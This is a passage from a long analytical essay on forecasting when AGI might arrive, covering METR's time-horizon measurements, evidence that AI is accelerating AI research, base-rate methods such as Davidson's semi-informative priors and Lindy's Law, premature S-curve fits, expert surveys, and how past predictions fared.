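A curve through two points is crude, and 80% lies well outside the measured success rates, but the curve gives the same 16 minutes that Naam reached by a different method. It also suggests that agents became much better at long tasks without becoming much more reliable at short ones. At 50% success, the horizon on OpenAI's work and METR's 27 hours differ by a factor of about twelve, which is close to what the contractors' unfamiliarity could explain. The real-world horizon also doubled about every five months, slower than METR's latest figure but faster than its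 original one.

If the gap stays the same size, it only delays the dates calculated above. A twelvefold gap equals 3.6 doublings, or about 13 months at METR's current pace. If OpenAI's own doubling time of five months holds instead, its agents would reach tasks that take a working month, at 50% success, in about 31 months, in spring 2029. At 80% success the same calculation gives well over a decade, but it depends on a change of less than four minutes, which small errors in the success rates could create or erase. Naam is right that METR's chart overstates what agents can do unsupervised at work. His claim that the gap is growing is strong for work that has to be reliable, but much weaker for work that someone will check.

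### Is AI speeding up its own development?

Either pace could change if AI speeds up AI research. METR studied this at Anthropic from August to October 2026, with access to internal data and unreleased models, and conducted about 15 interviews. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by Zvi Mowshowitz, quotes excerpts from METR's report, which found that scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch index had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR judged overall that progress on well-specified tasks had roughly doubled in pace, though it would not be surprised by a factor of 1.3 or 3.

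METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause of the current acceleration. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) gives METR's estimate, which METR called very uncertain, that about 80% of the acceleration came from using AI, mostly as an assistant to human researchers. Naam cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who think that higher spending and other inputs explain much of it. Both explanations could be partly right, since money pays for staff, data and experiments as well as compute.

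Outsiders can't settle this and have to take METR's judgment largely on trust, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, admitted that the removal makes METR's work harder to check. In a statement carried by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he said that the details were commercially sensitive and could help others go faster. Both reasons are plausible, but Anthropic was also preparing to sell shares to the public.

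The evidence that remains public is weaker. Anthropic's staff estimated that the latest model made them about 12 times as productive, but METR considered this very weak evidence. METR's 2025 trial had found that programmers could be wrong about whether AI helped them. METR also warned that the index covers tasks that are easy to check, and that progress before October 2025 may have been unusually slow.

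*ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), a report by the Russian technology site iXBT, puts OpenAI's progress on its own version of the index at 16.4 points a year since August 2025. That is only about 17% faster than the 14 points a year Epoch estimates for leading models since late 2024. The periods overlap, which makes any acceleration look smaller, but heavy use of agents had not obviously doubled OpenAI's pace. Some of Anthropic's faster progress may have come from catching up with its rivals, as Naam argues.

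METR has also tested whether agents can do research more cheaply than people, using a public contest in which volunteers try to train a small language model as quickly as possible. METR estimated that people spend about $2,500 worth of working time on each 1% improvement, including time spent on ideas that fail. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports that two of six models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, made real improvements, of about 1% and 1.5%. No model was more cost-effective than people on budgets above about $3,300. The test covered a single task that volunteers had already optimised heavily, and newer models have come out since. But the result fits METR's finding at Anthropic that AI still helps mainly as an assistant.

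### Mathematics and work that is hard to check

The clearest successes of 2026 came in mathematics. In November, Claude and the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge proved the Riemann hypothesis, which states that all zeros of the zeta function, apart from a simple known set, lie on a single line. The zeta function is closely connected to the prime numbers, and the result tightly limits how far the number of primes up to any point can stray from a smooth estimate.

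The proof is in Lean, a language that lets a program check every step. Mowshowitz reports in *AI #196* that the first version had 17.4 million lines and that Anthropic then used Claude to cut it to 76,000. A person can't realistically read 17 million lines, but nobody has to in order to know that the theorem is true, and few jobs offer a similar way to check work.

Skeptics therefore expect the gains from reasoning training to stay concentrated in work that a computer can check. Epoch AI found some support for this. It detected faster progress on three measures, mostly in programming and mathematics, and cautioned that progress in other kinds of work might not have sped up as much.

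METR added tasks that require judgment to its November tests, including one in which models designed new AI evaluations. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR's staff considered none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. But METR rates designs by newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier.

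Believers can take that improvement as a sign that skills do carry over, only more slowly. The Riemann proof also supports this view, because finding it required judging which approach was worth months of effort, and a computer can't check that judgment as it can a finished proof. However, some of the judgment may have come from Alpöge. A model can also try many approaches when a failed attempt uses only computing time, whereas a company can't try a thousand strategies and keep the one that works.

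OpenAI's figures don't fit a simple division between checkable and uncheckable work. Code for serving models is relatively easy to test, yet agents succeeded at only 25% of those tasks, compared with 69% of communication tasks, where quality is a matter of opinion. People may simply judge a message more leniently than a program. Serving code may also be hard because it has to work with a large existing system. In that case, knowledge of the system, which reasoning training alone would not supply, matters more than whether a computer can check the result.

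## What past stalls imply about the next ones

Skeptics cite the earlier stalls as a reason to expect another, while believers point out how often progress resumed. The table compares the five main stalls and sorts their causes into the four kinds of wall: a limit in principle, a shortage of some input, costs that grow too fast, and faulty measurement.

| Stall | Main cause | Kind of wall | Length | What ended it | Did the same paradigm resume? |
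|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural networks with one trained layer, from about 1965 | No dependable way to train more layers | Limit in principle, but only for a single layer | About 20 years | Backpropagation | Yes |
| Symbolic search, from the late 1960s | Combinatorial explosion | Costs | About 10 years | Expert systems, which used specialists' knowledge | Partly, with narrower aims |
| Expert systems, from about 1987 | Labour of writing and updating rules | Costs | Never ended | Nothing; neural networks overtook them | No |
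| Neural networks, from the 1990s | Too little data and computing power | Shortage | 15 to 20 years | Graphics chips, ImageNet and better units | Yes |
| Pre-training at OpenAI, from 2023 | Cost of larger models, some shortage of data | Costs | Almost 3 years | Reasoning training filled the gap, then pre-training improved | Yes |

The same paradigm clearly resumed after three of the five stalls, but five cases are too few to give a useful recovery rate. Even if they were a random sample, the true rate could be anywhere from about 15% to 95%. They aren't a random sample, because histories of AI mostly leave out approaches that failed and never came back. The lengths of the stalls are also rough, since Muehlhauser found histories that date the end of the early optimism to 1966, to 1973 or to some years after 1974. The cause of a stall doesn't predict its length, since rising costs caused both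 the shortest stall and the one that never ended.

### Seventy years without AGI

Another approach ignores the individual stalls and uses only the fact that nobody has built AGI yet. Davidson (2021), in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, tried this for Open Philanthropy. He defined AGI as software that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any person, at no greater cost. He treated each year since the Dartmouth workshop of 1956 as a trial with the same unknown chance of producing it. A forecaster starts with a chance of 1/N for the first year and lowers it after every failure. After n failures, the chance for the next year is:

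1/(N + n)

To get the chance over k years, the forecaster multiplies the yearly chances of failure together and subtracts the result from 1. Most of the terms cancel, leaving k/(N + n + k − 1). For ten-year periods this gives:

| Chance in the first year | Chance in the first ten years | Chance in the next ten years, after 70 failures |
|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 91% | 12% |
| 1/100 | 9% | 6% |
| 1/300 | 3.2% | 2.6% |
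| 1/1,000 | 1.0% | 0.9% |

The top row uses Laplace's rule of succession, a formula for someone who knows nothing about the subject. It implies that the founders of AI had a 91% chance of building AGI within a decade. Davidson rejects it because ambitious research rarely succeeds so fast. He prefers a 1/300 chance of success in the first year. From that starting point, 70 years of failure lower the chance of AGI in the next ten years only from 3.2% to 2.6%. The forecast is low because AGI looked hard from the beginning, which weakens the common skeptical argument that decades of failure are strong evidence in themselves.

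The result therefore depends mostly on N. Davidson chose 300 after comparing AGI with four other kinds of achievement. He listed 11 ambitious goals that scientists and engineers eventually reached, which took a median of 75 years, and allowed for the goals that nobody reached. He also considered how rarely a technology transforms work, how many such technologies researchers are pursuing now, and how often mathematicians settle notable conjectures. An open conjecture had about a 1 in 170 chance of being settled in any year. Davidson called all four arguments weak, and the last now shows how the method can fail when tools change, because the old rate stopped being a good guide once models began solving open problems one after another in 2026.

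A commenter on *Grokking semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, a summary of Davidson's report, objects that AI research has no clear-cut "first trial", let alone one with a sensible probability. But that probability can also be expressed as a waiting time. In Davidson's model, a first-year chance of 1/300 implies an even chance of success within 299 years. It is reasonable to ask how long someone in 1956 should have expected AGI to take, although people will disagree about the answer.

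### Years, researchers or compute

Davidson also tried counting each 1% increase in the total research effort so far as a trial, instead of each year. He used percentages because the number of researchers in many fields grew exponentially during the twentieth century while technology advanced at a roughly constant rate, so each additional researcher achieved less. He set the chance of success on the first trial so that a field growing by 4.3% a year, the average for American research, would get the same forecast as it did with yearly trials. AI research was growing by about 11% a year, so each year counted as roughly two and a half years in an average field.

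In a third version, a trial is a 1% increase in the compute used for the largest training run. Davidson's chances of AGI by the end of 2036, given none by the end of 2020, were:

| Trial | Low | Central | High | High, counting from 2000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A calendar year | 1% | 4% | 9% | 12% |
| 1% more research effort | 2% | 8% | 15% | 25% |
| 1% more training compute | 2% | 15% | 22% | 28% |

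The last column excludes failures before 2000, roughly when computing power comparable to a brain's first became affordable. Davidson combined the three versions, allowed some probability that AGI is impossible, and got 8%, with a plausible range of 1% to 18%.

Compute has grown faster than in Davidson's lower scenario, where the largest training run of 2036 would cost $100 million and use about 2,000 times as much compute as GPT-3. If the largest runs have grown fourfold a year, as Genewein and colleagues estimate, developers passed that amount of compute within six years of GPT-3. Another decade at the same pace would add about as many factors of ten as Davidson's higher scenario did for the whole period from 2020 to 2036.

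### How long should a trend last?

Davidson estimated when a run of failures might end. In May 2026 the blogger Scott Alexander applied similar reasoning to a run of successes, the rapid improvement of AI. In his Astral Codex Ten post *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, he recommends expecting a trend that nobody understands to last about as long again as it already has. He calls this rule Lindy's Law.

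The rule assumes that an observer is equally likely to come across the trend at any point in its life. A trend of age T ends within another t years only if more than T/(T + t) of its life is already over. The chance of that is t/(T + t). Alexander dates the scaling trend to 2019, which makes it seven years old, so its chance of ending within two years is 2/9, or 22%.

This is reassuring for a two-year extrapolation but much less so for a ten-year one, since a seven-year-old trend has a 59% chance (10/17) of ending within ten years. The trend's age is also debatable. According to the forum post *METR time horizons now 10x/year*, time horizons grew about threefold a year before 2024 and have since grown about tenfold. Epoch AI links a similar acceleration to the first reasoning models. If the faster trend began with the release of o1's preview in September 2024, it is just over two years old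 and has a 47% chance of ending within two more. The forum post predicted a slowdown in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a sizable share of compute. The slowdown had not come by November 2026, when the 3.6-month doubling time reported by Kinniment and colleagues still meant tenfold growth a year.

Skeptics can apply the same rule to the absence of AGI. After 70 years without it, the median wait is another 70 years, and the chance of AGI within ten years is 10/80, or about 12%. Davidson's formula gave almost the same figure for a first-year chance of 1/2, because Alexander's rule is Davidson's formula with N set to 1. Alexander's rule treats success in the first year, 1956, as certain, which is a higher chance than Laplace's rule gives. A skeptic who uses it to argue for a long wait is therefore starting from an assumption that favors believers.

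### Choosing the clock

The same rule gives very different waits for AGI depending on what the forecaster counts:

| Clock | Time until AGI has an even chance |
|---|---|
| Years since 1956 | 70 years |
| Years since 2000 | 26 years |
| Factors of ten in training compute since 1956 | About 35 years |
| Total years of work by AI researchers | About 7 years |
| Arithmetic operations in the largest training run | 6 months |

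The last three rows assume that recent growth continues, at 11% a year for research and fourfold a year for compute. By Davidson's figures, the compute available for the largest run grew by nearly 18 orders of magnitude between 1956 and 2020, and fourfold yearly growth has since added three to four more. Counting people gives such an early date because, as a commenter on *Report on semi-informative priors for AI timelines* noticed, the median is only one doubling away if their number grows exponentially.

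Raw totals are hard to defend because they treat every additional researcher or operation as equally useful. Measuring time in operations has also failed repeatedly. At fourfold growth a year, the largest training run has doubled about 12 times since 2020, and each time this method would have given AGI an even chance of arriving before the next doubling.

Counting by calendar years has the opposite fault. It gives 1958 the same weight as 2026, although a dollar now buys more than 100 billion times as much computing as it did in 1958. Even neighbouring years can differ, as METR found when it studied Anthropic's recent acceleration.

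Of the five clocks, counting factors of ten in compute is the most defensible. It fits the scaling laws, in which each tenfold increase in compute cuts the loss by a similar percentage, and the recovery of neural networks in 2012. It fits the single-layer stall badly, because more compute would not have supplied backpropagation. If compute grows fourfold a year for ten more years, this clock gives AGI about a 22% chance of arriving in that time. The figure would be lower if it allowed for how hard AGI looked in 1956, as Davidson does.

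None of these clocks accounts for what current systems can do. Davidson listed this as a weakness and thought it made his near-term forecasts too high, because the systems of 2021 were nowhere near AGI. By late 2026, the same omission probably makes them too low. Models have gone from completing tasks of a few minutes to completing tasks of many hours, and that progress is much more likely if AGI is close than if it is centuries away. The base rate is a reasonable starting point, but a forecast based on it alone leaves out most of the evidence.

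### Fitting an S-curve too early

Some skeptics try to find the ceiling in the data themselves. The usual S-curve is the logistic:

h = K / (1 + e^(−r(t − t₀)))

In this case h is the time horizon at date t, K is the ceiling and r is the early growth rate. The date t₀ is the inflection point, where growth stops speeding up and h is exactly half of K. Long before t₀, the formula is almost the same as K × e^(r(t − t₀)), an ordinary exponential. Doubling K and moving t₀ later by one doubling time leaves that exponential unchanged. Early data therefore fit a low ceiling and a high one equally well, as these two curves show:

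| Exponential trend | S-curve with a 16-hour ceiling | S-curve with a 1,600-hour ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 15 minutes | 15 minutes |
| 1 hour | 56 minutes | 1 hour |
| 4 hours | 3 hours 12 minutes | 3 hours 59 minutes |
| 16 hours | 8 hours | 15 hours 50 minutes |
| 64 hours | 12 hours 48 minutes | 61 hours 32 minutes |

When the trend reaches one hour, the two curves are only four minutes apart. METR's confidence interval for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model at that level, was more than an hour wide. One reason METR gives against fitting a logistic curve is that small differences in early data can lead to "wildly different asymptotes".

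In *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026) of the University of Pennsylvania fitted an S-curve to METR's time-horizon results for 15 leading models, up to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, released in November 2025. They put the inflection point at 6 June 2025, which meant that growth was already slowing. METR estimated horizons of about 1.5 hours for o3, released that April, and 2 hours 17 minutes for GPT-5, released that August. A ceiling of twice the June horizon would therefore be between about three and four and a half hours.

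Their paper is dated 9 February 2026. METR had already estimated a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, which was not in their data. But *Claude Opus 4.5 achieves 50%-time horizon of around 4 hrs 49 mins* gives a confidence interval of 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes, too wide to refute the curve. On 20 February METR added Claude Opus 4.6, at about 12 hours. By then METR had revised its tasks and raised GPT-5's horizon to 3 hours 34 minutes, so adjusting the curve fairly for the revision would raise its ceiling to at most about seven hours. The estimate for Opus 4.6 was well above that, although its confidence interval started at five hours. The 27 hours that METR reported in November left little doubt that horizons had passed the ceiling.

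The fitting method made this error more likely. METR fits the logarithms of the horizons, but Ge and colleagues minimized squared errors in the horizons themselves, so a 20% error on a two-hour horizon counted 3,600 times as much as a 20% error on a two-minute one. The few newest models, released over little more than a year, therefore largely determined where the curve bent.

A simpler forecast did better. In spring 2025, a commenter on *METR's preliminary evaluation of o3 and o4-mini* calculated that if horizons kept doubling every 3.5 months, they would reach 16 hours, about the limit of METR's tasks, in another 12 months. METR warned about that limit in May 2026, about a month later than predicted. But an exponential forecast stays accurate until the trend ends, so its accuracy so far is little evidence of when the trend will end.

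Nguyen and Fithian found a flat stretch between 2 and 30 minutes, which is another reason it is hard to infer limits from the curve's shape. Given that stretch, models should have crossed the range unusually fast and then slowed down, but METR's estimates show no such slowdown. Horizons doubled about every 5.6 months between GPT-4 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and about every 4.4 months from then until November 2026. The comparison is rough because the last estimate comes from a different set of tasks.

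Alexander puts the Pennsylvania curve first in a list of premature S-curves. It also includes United Nations forecasts that falling birth rates would soon level off, and energy forecasts that repeatedly expected solar power to stop growing. He chose cases that suit his argument, and he is a little unfair to Ge and colleagues, who wrote that they wanted to show how fragile the exponential forecasts were, not to make a rigorous forecast of their own.

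Their second model is also more interesting than the curve he mocks. It multiplies one S-curve for the underlying language model by another for reasoning. They proved that a product of several evenly spaced S-curves keeps growing fast until the last inflection point and then flattens. This resembles the "cascade of S-curves" that Fisher and Severini describe in Kurzweil's work, but it doesn't assume, as Kurzweil does, that another curve will always follow. The fit put the inflection points at November 2024 for language models and June 2026 for reasoning, and it predicted a plateau soon afterwards. Horizons kept growing and pre-training recovered, so these dates look wrong too. It is still true that if progress is a series of S-curves, it lasts only as long as new ones keep arriving.

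### How long would a new paradigm take?

If LLMs level off before AGI, the timing of AGI depends on how soon something better arrives. Astral Codex Ten's *New Paradigms Won't Save You* assumes for the sake of argument that AGI needs another advance as large as the transformer. The transformer is nine years old, so Alexander's rule gives a 25% chance of an equal advance within three years and a 50% chance within nine. For an advance as large as modern deep learning, which he dates to 2010, the rule gives about a 25% chance within five years. Even if LeCun or Marcus is right that LLMs are not enough, AGI could arrive by the early 2030s.

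That is a fair reply to anyone who treats "it needs a new paradigm" as meaning "it is decades away". But AGI may need more than one advance. Suppose that learning on the job and understanding the physical world each require a separate advance as large as the transformer, and that the two are independent. The rule gives each a 53% chance within ten years, so the chance of both is only 28%. Davidson tested models in which AGI has several parts, and they slightly raised his forecast, but only because he assumed nothing about how many parts were still missing. A skeptic who can show that two or more are missing has a stronger case.

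Alexander's own list of landmarks has nothing between the multi-layer perceptron in 1967 and modern deep learning in 2010. In 1976, nine years into that gap, his rule would also have given a 25% chance of a breakthrough within three years. The wait lasted another 34 years. The rule would have given a 21% chance of a wait at least that long, so this case doesn't refute it.

A greater problem is that he chose the landmarks with hindsight. All of them led to today's LLMs, and he left out expert systems because they did not. Someone making the same calculation in 1985 might have used XCON as the first landmark and expected the next advance to build on it.

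Alexander also argues that a new paradigm would start wherever LLMs stop and continue at the same rate. AI companies have little reason to risk trying an alternative while scaling works. If scaling failed, he expects a few months of confusion while they tried existing proposals. They would have the chips and data centres to train a promising one at full size immediately. ChatGPT came five years after the transformer, but he attributes most of that delay to scaling up, which companies have now done.

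The shift to reasoning models in 2024 is the best evidence for this view. OpenAI had a working method before the public heard about the plateau, and progress sped up. But reasoning training added a stage to the training of the same language models, so the episode doesn't show how fast companies could replace those models with something else.

The older cases are less encouraging. About 20 years passed between the failure of single-layer networks and the success of backpropagation, and nothing resumed the work of expert systems. AlexNet started well beyond the point where rival methods had stopped, but only after neural networks had spent well over a decade out of favour. Alexander's example of the airspeed record shows that a series of successive technologies can end. One type of engine replaced another until ramjets reached about 3,500 km/h, and then nobody had enough reason to pay for a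 successor.

Believers can answer that the field now has far more researchers and computing power than it did during those gaps, so it can test ideas much faster. That should shorten the wait if the right idea already exists and people recognise it. But the idea may not exist yet, or people may neglect it for years, as they did backpropagation.

One reader replying on Astral Codex Ten cites Byrnes's argument that nobody can turn an LLM into a system that keeps learning, and that nobody can predict how long the alternative will take. Another thinks companies have held back on such systems for commercial reasons, because each customer would need a separate copy of the model and would have to start again whenever a new version came out. If so, their absence today is weak evidence that they are hard to build. That absence also means companies have no proven replacement ready if LLMs stop improving.

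## Forecasts from 1972 to 2026 and how they have held up

Base rates don't account for what current systems can do, so most published forecasts rely on the judgment of people who follow AI closely. In a 1972 survey, most experts gave dates for human-level AI that were too early. Since 2024, forecasters have mostly expected particular abilities, especially in mathematics, to arrive later than they did.

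### Surveys of researchers

In 1972 Donald Michie, whose Edinburgh laboratory would soon lose its funding after the Lighthill report, asked 67 British and American computer scientists when a computer would show intelligence at the level of an adult human. Of these, 27% said within 20 years, 32% said 20 to 50 years, and 42% said longer. The first group was wrong by 1992 and the second by 2022, so 59% were too early. The largest group, who said more than 50 years, has been right so far, which fits Muehlhauser's suspicion that the famous optimists of the period were not typical.

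The main modern series of surveys comes from the research group AI Impacts, which emails people who have recently published at leading machine learning venues. Its *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) repeated almost all the questions from the 2016 survey and again drew respondents from two conferences. Later rounds drew them from six venues. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news article, gives the results of the fourth round, which took place in December 2024 but whose results came out only in September 2026.

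| Survey | Respondents | Even chance of HLMI | Years away | Even chance of full automation of labour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 45 | – |
| 2022 | 738 | 2059 | 37 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 24 | 2116 |
| December 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 | 18 | 2098 |

The forecast date for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) hardly changed in six years, then moved 12 years earlier between 2022 and 2023, after the release of ChatGPT. Even in the latest round, the forecast dates for the two milestones are 56 years apart.

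Each respondent gives only three points, such as the years by which HLMI has a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of existing. Analysts fit a smooth curve to each person's points and then combine the curves. Adamczewski (2024) notes that both steps involve judgment calls in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* The exact years are therefore less reliable than the direction in which they have moved.

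Only 10% of the people invited to the latest survey round replied. AI Impacts thinks the responses under-represent researchers at the leading companies, who publish less than they used to. These researchers would probably have given earlier dates. The answers also predate almost everything that reasoning models have done.

The survey's median respondent did not expect AI to solve a mathematics problem as hard as the Millennium Prize problems, seven questions that carry a million-dollar prize each, until about 2054. Todd (2026) points out in *AI wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* that AI solved one in September 2026. This 28-year error shows that publishing AI research is little help in predicting what AI will do next, though it doesn't mean that the date for HLMI is off by as much.

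Skeptics more often cite a 2025 survey by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society. About three quarters of the 475 respondents, most of them academics, thought it unlikely or very unlikely that "scaling up current AI approaches" would yield AGI. The question covered only one route to AGI and no dates, so the result does not show that experts think AGI is far away, though people often summarise it that way. Respondents also had to decide for themselves whether training models to reason or giving them better memory counted as scaling or as something new.

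In October 2026, the news site Cybernews ran a smaller online survey of 103 researchers, defining AGI as a system that does a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, including tasks it was not trained for. According to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, 52.4% thought that AGI would take a fundamental breakthrough, and only 19.4% were confident that current methods were enough. Yet 22.3% thought that AGI already existed, and another 43.7% expected it within five years. Together with the 52.4% who thought a breakthrough was needed, these two groups add up to 118.4%, so at least 18% of the researchers must believe both that AGI takes a breakthrough and that it already exists or will within five years.

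### Platforms and panels

Metaculus, a website that pools forecasts from the public, has separate questions on "weak" and "strong" AGI. The strong version requires one system to pass a two-hour Turing test and assemble a model car, among other things. Sarma and colleagues report that estimates on questions of this kind fell from 50 years away to five years away as of 2025, even where the test includes robotics. But a system could pass a fixed list of tests and still be bad at ordinary jobs, so these dates are not comparable with the HLMI dates.

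The Forecasting Research Institute mostly avoids the word AGI and asks about specific events. Its panel includes AI experts, members of the public and "superforecasters", people with an unusually good record of predicting world events. In the first results, from November 2025, the experts disagreed widely. Wladawsky-Berger (2025) reports that the most optimistic quarter gave an 81% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem, or help substantially, by 2040, while the least optimistic quarter gave 30%. AI did this less than a year after the results came out.

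Wladawsky-Berger also repeats a widely quoted misstatement of the panel's forecast, that there is a 23% chance of "rapid" AI progress by 2030. According to a correction quoted under the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP*, experts were predicting what share of panel members would later say that events had most resembled the rapid scenario. An expert could be nearly certain that progress will be moderate and still answer 23% if they expect panel members to disagree about what happened.

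In spring 2026 the panel forecast METR's time horizons at 80% success. The median expert gave an even chance that a model would manage eight-hour tasks by 2030, while superforecasters said 2028 and the public 2037. For the end of 2026, all three groups expected between 3 and 3.5 hours, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*. The survey opened on 20 April, and by Todd's account a model reached three hours that month. In October, Todd thought models were on track to reach six hours by the end of the year. Eight hours is less than half a doubling beyond that, so the experts' 2030 date already looks about three years too late.

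### "AI 2027" and its revisions

In April 2025 a small nonprofit, the AI Futures Project, published a scenario in which AI takes over AI research during 2027 and quickly becomes superintelligent. Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025), in *AI 2027*, treated 2027 as the single most likely year, but each thought it more likely than not that AGI would come later. The project now forecasts three milestones:

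- **Automated Coder:** an AI company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI for programming.
- **Superhuman AI Researcher:** the company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than employ the best human researchers without AI.
- **Top-Expert-Dominating AI:** AI is at least as good as the top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The project uses this as its definition of AGI, and it is much stricter than matching a typical skilled adult.

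The dates have moved in both directions. The project's leader, Daniel Kokotajlo, and his colleague Eli Lifland publish their own medians.

| Published | Forecast |
|---|---|
| December 2025 | Automated Coder in late 2029 (Kokotajlo) or early 2032 (Lifland) |
| April 2026 | Automated Coder in mid-2028 (Kokotajlo) or mid-2030 (Lifland) |
| August 2026 | Slightly earlier; even chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher before 2029 (Kokotajlo) |
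| November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher likely in 2027; 35% to 65% chance of Top-Expert-Dominating AI before 2028 |

In December the project's model put superintelligence at 2034, and Kokotajlo wrote that progress was "somewhat slower" than the scenario, according to The Independent's *AI 'could be last technology humanity ever builds'*. In February Lifland and Kokotajlo's (2026) *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* compared the scenario's numbers with events and found that progress was running at about 65% of the predicted pace. They later raised this to 75%. They were grading their own predictions, but they disclosed an error in the graph they had published. Because of the error, time horizons had grown at only 0.66 times the pace on the graph, although they had grown at 1.04 times the pace the model implied.

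The November revision came mainly from METR's study of Anthropic. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) take METR's estimates to mean that AI alone makes progress at Anthropic about 1.7 times as fast as it would be without AI. In August, even Kokotajlo's version of their model had given less than a 4% chance of an effect that large by November. When they kept only the model runs that matched the new figure, the median date for a Superhuman AI Researcher became February 2027. Simpler extrapolations gave dates from July 2027 to mid-2028.

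This agreement between methods is imprecise, and it is less impressive than it looks because most of the new evidence comes from one company. METR's range for the acceleration runs from 1.3 to 3. If AI caused 80% of the acceleration, its own contribution would be about 1.2 at the low end and 2.4 at the high end, and the lower figure would have been consistent with the model's predictions. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam extends his criticism of METR's chart to these forecasts.

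### Which predictions came true

The table shows how some well-known predictions turned out, including only those whose dates have passed or whose outcomes are already clear. Todd collected several of them. The verdicts on Elon Musk's and Sam Altman's predictions come from AI Forecast Ledger, a site that grades prominent claims about AI (*Every AI forecast, graded against reality*, 2026).

| Forecast | Predicted | What happened |
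|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters, 2022 | 2.3% chance of AI gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | Gold in July 2025 |
| Todd, August 2025 | 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
| Superforecasters | $90 billion in combined yearly revenue for OpenAI and Anthropic by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| *AI 2027*, April 2025 | 85% on SWE-bench Verified, a programming test, by mid-2025 | 74.5% |
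| Dario Amodei, March 2025 | AI writing 90% of code within three to six months | True at some companies, but not generally |
| Elon Musk | AI smarter than any human by the end of 2025 | Missed |
| Sam Altman | AI agents joining the workforce in 2025 | Graded as missed |

A single surprise is weak evidence about a forecaster's skill. If superforecasters give 2.3% to many unrelated events, about one in 43 should happen. But AI experts also gave the olympiad gold far too low a probability, 8.6%, and AI's progress in mathematics continued to surprise nearly everyone. When Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, predicted in July 2025 how far AI would get in mathematics, Gary Marcus called the prediction "pure fantasy". Todd gave a 7% chance that AI would solve a major open problem by the end of 2027.

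Kokotajlo's best-known success is a scenario for 2026 that he wrote in August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT. He foresaw models that reason by writing out their steps, training runs costing $100 million and sweeping American limits on chip exports. He expected AI-written propaganda to divide the internet more than it has, but few forecasts of that length have been as accurate.

Amodei defends his prediction about code. In February 2026 he said that it had not come true across the industry but had at Anthropic, where models were doing all of "today's" software engineering tasks. Observer's *Revisiting the AGI Timeline* (2026) reports that the head of Claude Code said in January that AI wrote "pretty much 100%" of the company's code. Zvi Mowshowitz still calls the prediction clearly wrong, and he is right, since Amodei had not limited it to his own company. Altman's prediction is harder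 to judge. Programming agents came into wide use in 2025, but few offices treated them as colleagues.

Todd concludes that company leaders were only a little too optimistic, and that anyone who read their "six months" as six to 18 months would have made good predictions. That rule works for Anthropic's Amodei, but not for Musk or for Geoffrey Hinton's forecast about radiologists. Todd had argued that there was a good chance of AGI by 2030, and his conclusion favors that view. AI Forecast Ledger reports nearly the opposite result, with one of five settled forecasts correct. But it selects the most attention-grabbing predictions, so its tally is a poor guide to forecasts in general.

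Skeptics have tended to underestimate what a model could do on a defined task, while believers have tended to expect changes to whole occupations too early. In *AI Is Looking More and More Like a Normal Technology*, Hanania similarly credits those who expected AI to improve fast but asks where the growth and the job losses are. Most forecasters, including Todd, correctly expected no large effect on output or employment by now.

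### From benchmarks to AGI

A forecaster can be good at predicting test scores and still have no idea when AGI will arrive. New scores come out every few weeks, so forecasters can learn from their mistakes, as Todd did when he realised that progress after 2024 was following a faster trend. No forecast of AGI has come true yet, and strict forecasts of its date can't be shown to be well calibrated until some have.

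There is also no agreed way to convert one into the other. Patel once asked the mathematics educator Grant Sanderson whether an AI that won gold at the olympiad wouldn't simply be AGI. Sanderson said it would be one more benchmark, and Patel later told him in *Grant Sanderson* that he had been right. The superforecasters who gave the medal a 2.3% chance were badly wrong, but someone who had known in advance that an AI would win it and inferred AGI from that would have made a more important mistake.

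The AI Futures Project has to make the same conversion. Its original model assumes that companies can automate coding once time horizons reach some length. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) explains that in April 2026 Kokotajlo cut the length he required, at 80% success, from three years to one because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. With horizons doubling every four months, that alone brings the date forward by more than six months, although no measurement of the required length had changed. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) acknowledged that it is unclear whether any finite horizon would be enough. The forecasters now prefer to extrapolate how much AI speeds up programmers, which is closer to what they want to predict but much harder to measure.

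### Who changed their minds

On 13 November, Dwarkesh Patel (2026) wrote in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* that AI would match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030. Earlier in 2026, he would have put superintelligence at least most of a decade away. His change of mind carries some weight because he had spent a year and a half arguing that models' inability to learn on the job would hold them back.

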